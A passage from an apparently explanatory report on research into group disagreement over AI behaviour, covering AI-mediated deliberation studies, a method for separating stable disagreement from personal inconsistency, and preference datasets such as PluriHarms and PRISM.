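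Participants rated a fixed position, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the discussions. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side, so a group split three to two scored 20 and a unanimous group scored 100. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average across the three main sets of groups. In one of these sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

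The average change was modest. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so a rise of 8 points corresponds to about one person joining the majority in every five discussions. Participants reported no change in their view in 60.3 percent of discussions.

Vague wording can't easily explain the rise, because the researchers measured it on fixed positions, not on the statements the system wrote. It could explain some of the support for the statements themselves. After two-thirds of the discussions, participants said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, although most reported that their view had not changed. But outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative than those by human mediators, which would be surprising if participants had supported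 the system's statements because they were vague.

Pressure from the majority is a more serious possibility, because views moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. To test whether learning what others thought was enough to cause this, the researchers had 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without mediation. Agreement in these groups did not change. This result also makes it unlikely that people gave more similar answers just because they were seeing the question a second time.

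However, the unmediated groups did not see a text presented as the group's common view, and people may give such a text more authority than separate opinions. Participants wrote and voted in private, which reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it. Researchers could measure the label's effect by showing another group the same statements labeled as one stranger's opinion.

The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 percent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side did not move significantly further toward that side.

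The researchers tested for political bias in the AI in a similar way, by checking whether groups moved toward a position when more of the AI's statements favored it. They found no significant relationship, although the estimate pointed in that direction. The test was not very sensitive, because the automated measure of a text's position correlated at only 0.64 with people's own ratings, so the AI may still have had a moderate influence. But groups also seemed to converge when they preferred a human mediator's statement, which suggests that mediation itself has an effect.

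Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people who matched the British population and had them all discuss the same nine questions, to test whether separate groups would move in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. There was weaker evidence of growing support for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net-zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

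Nobody knows whether these changes last, since participants gave their final ratings right after the discussions. The method may also work less well for some people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, warns that the model predicting people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write most naturally in non-standard English or another language.

The questions concerned public policy, where a group can look for a decision that most members accept. The same procedure could help people agree on a general rule for chatbots, such as when to refuse a request. It is less suited to deciding how long replies should be, because a chatbot can give each user the length they prefer.

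### Stable differences and passing ones

None of these studies fully separates disagreement between people from the inconsistency of each person. To do that for a two-way choice, a researcher needs the chance that two different people give different answers and the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. Each of these is twice a variance, the first for the whole population and the second for a typical person. The share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people is therefore:

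stable share = 1 − (chance that one person differs from themselves) / (chance that two people differ)

In one of the controversial kidney dilemmas, choices split 53 to 47, so two randomly chosen people would disagree about 50 percent of the time. People gave their usual answer 86.4 percent of the time. If everyone were equally consistent, one person's two answers would differ about 23.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.864 × 0.136), and the stable share of disagreement would be about 53 percent. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some people were much more consistent than others. In the uncontroversial dilemma, patient A received 99.7 percent of the choices, and people departed from their own usual answer about as rarely as they disagreed with each other, so almost all of the disagreement came from occasional slips.

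The only comparable figure for AI replies comes from the ten ChatGPT users who judged pairs of answers again after three days and kept the same preference 68 percent of the time. If people in general were that consistent and split evenly over a pair, the stable share of the disagreement would be about 36 percent (1 − 0.32/0.50). This estimate is very rough because it is based on so few people.

A better estimate would require a dataset in which many people judge the same replies and each person judges some of them twice. PluriHarms has 100 ratings of every prompt but no exact repetitions. Ghafouri and colleagues found some exact repetitions in PRISM, but its participants wrote their own messages, so different people seldom rated the same reply. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, but it was not designed to include repeated questions.

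Prediction is a partial substitute. If a person's ratings of some prompts help predict their ratings of others, part of the difference between people must be stable. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 either one person's ratings of 100 prompts or everyone's average ratings, and had it predict ratings of the other 50. On the 100-point scale, its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points with the person's own ratings and 25.4 with the averages. Newer models had average errors of at least about 19.5 points.

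Individual differences in PluriHarms are therefore partly predictable, even though demographic and psychological traits explain little of them. Some of the improvement may come from how people use the scale. A model that learns that one annotator gives high ratings to everything will predict that person's ratings better without learning anything about their values. Researchers could check this by subtracting each person's average rating and testing whether the model can still predict which prompts that person rates as more harmful than they usually do. The remaining error of almost 20 points includes both inconsistency in people's ratings and whatever the model failed to learn.

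### Where people stay divided

No single question has been tested with all of these methods. Religion comes closest. In PRISM, people who asked chatbots the same question about God preferred different replies, and in Community Alignment, people in all five countries were spread between traditional and secular replies. Neither result comes from asking the same people twice, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and neither shows that believers as a group preferred different replies from non-believers. A direct test would be to ask both groups to judge the same replies twice.

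People also disagree about when a chatbot should refuse. Annotators disagreed about refusals in MultiPref, which used comparisons, and about the harmfulness of borderline requests in PluriHarms, which used ratings. Much of this disagreement is about how to refuse, which may be partly a matter of tone. The cases are harder when some people want an answer and others think it would endanger someone. A chatbot can give a religious or a secular reply depending on the user, but people who fear that an answer will help someone commit a crime will object no matter who receives it.
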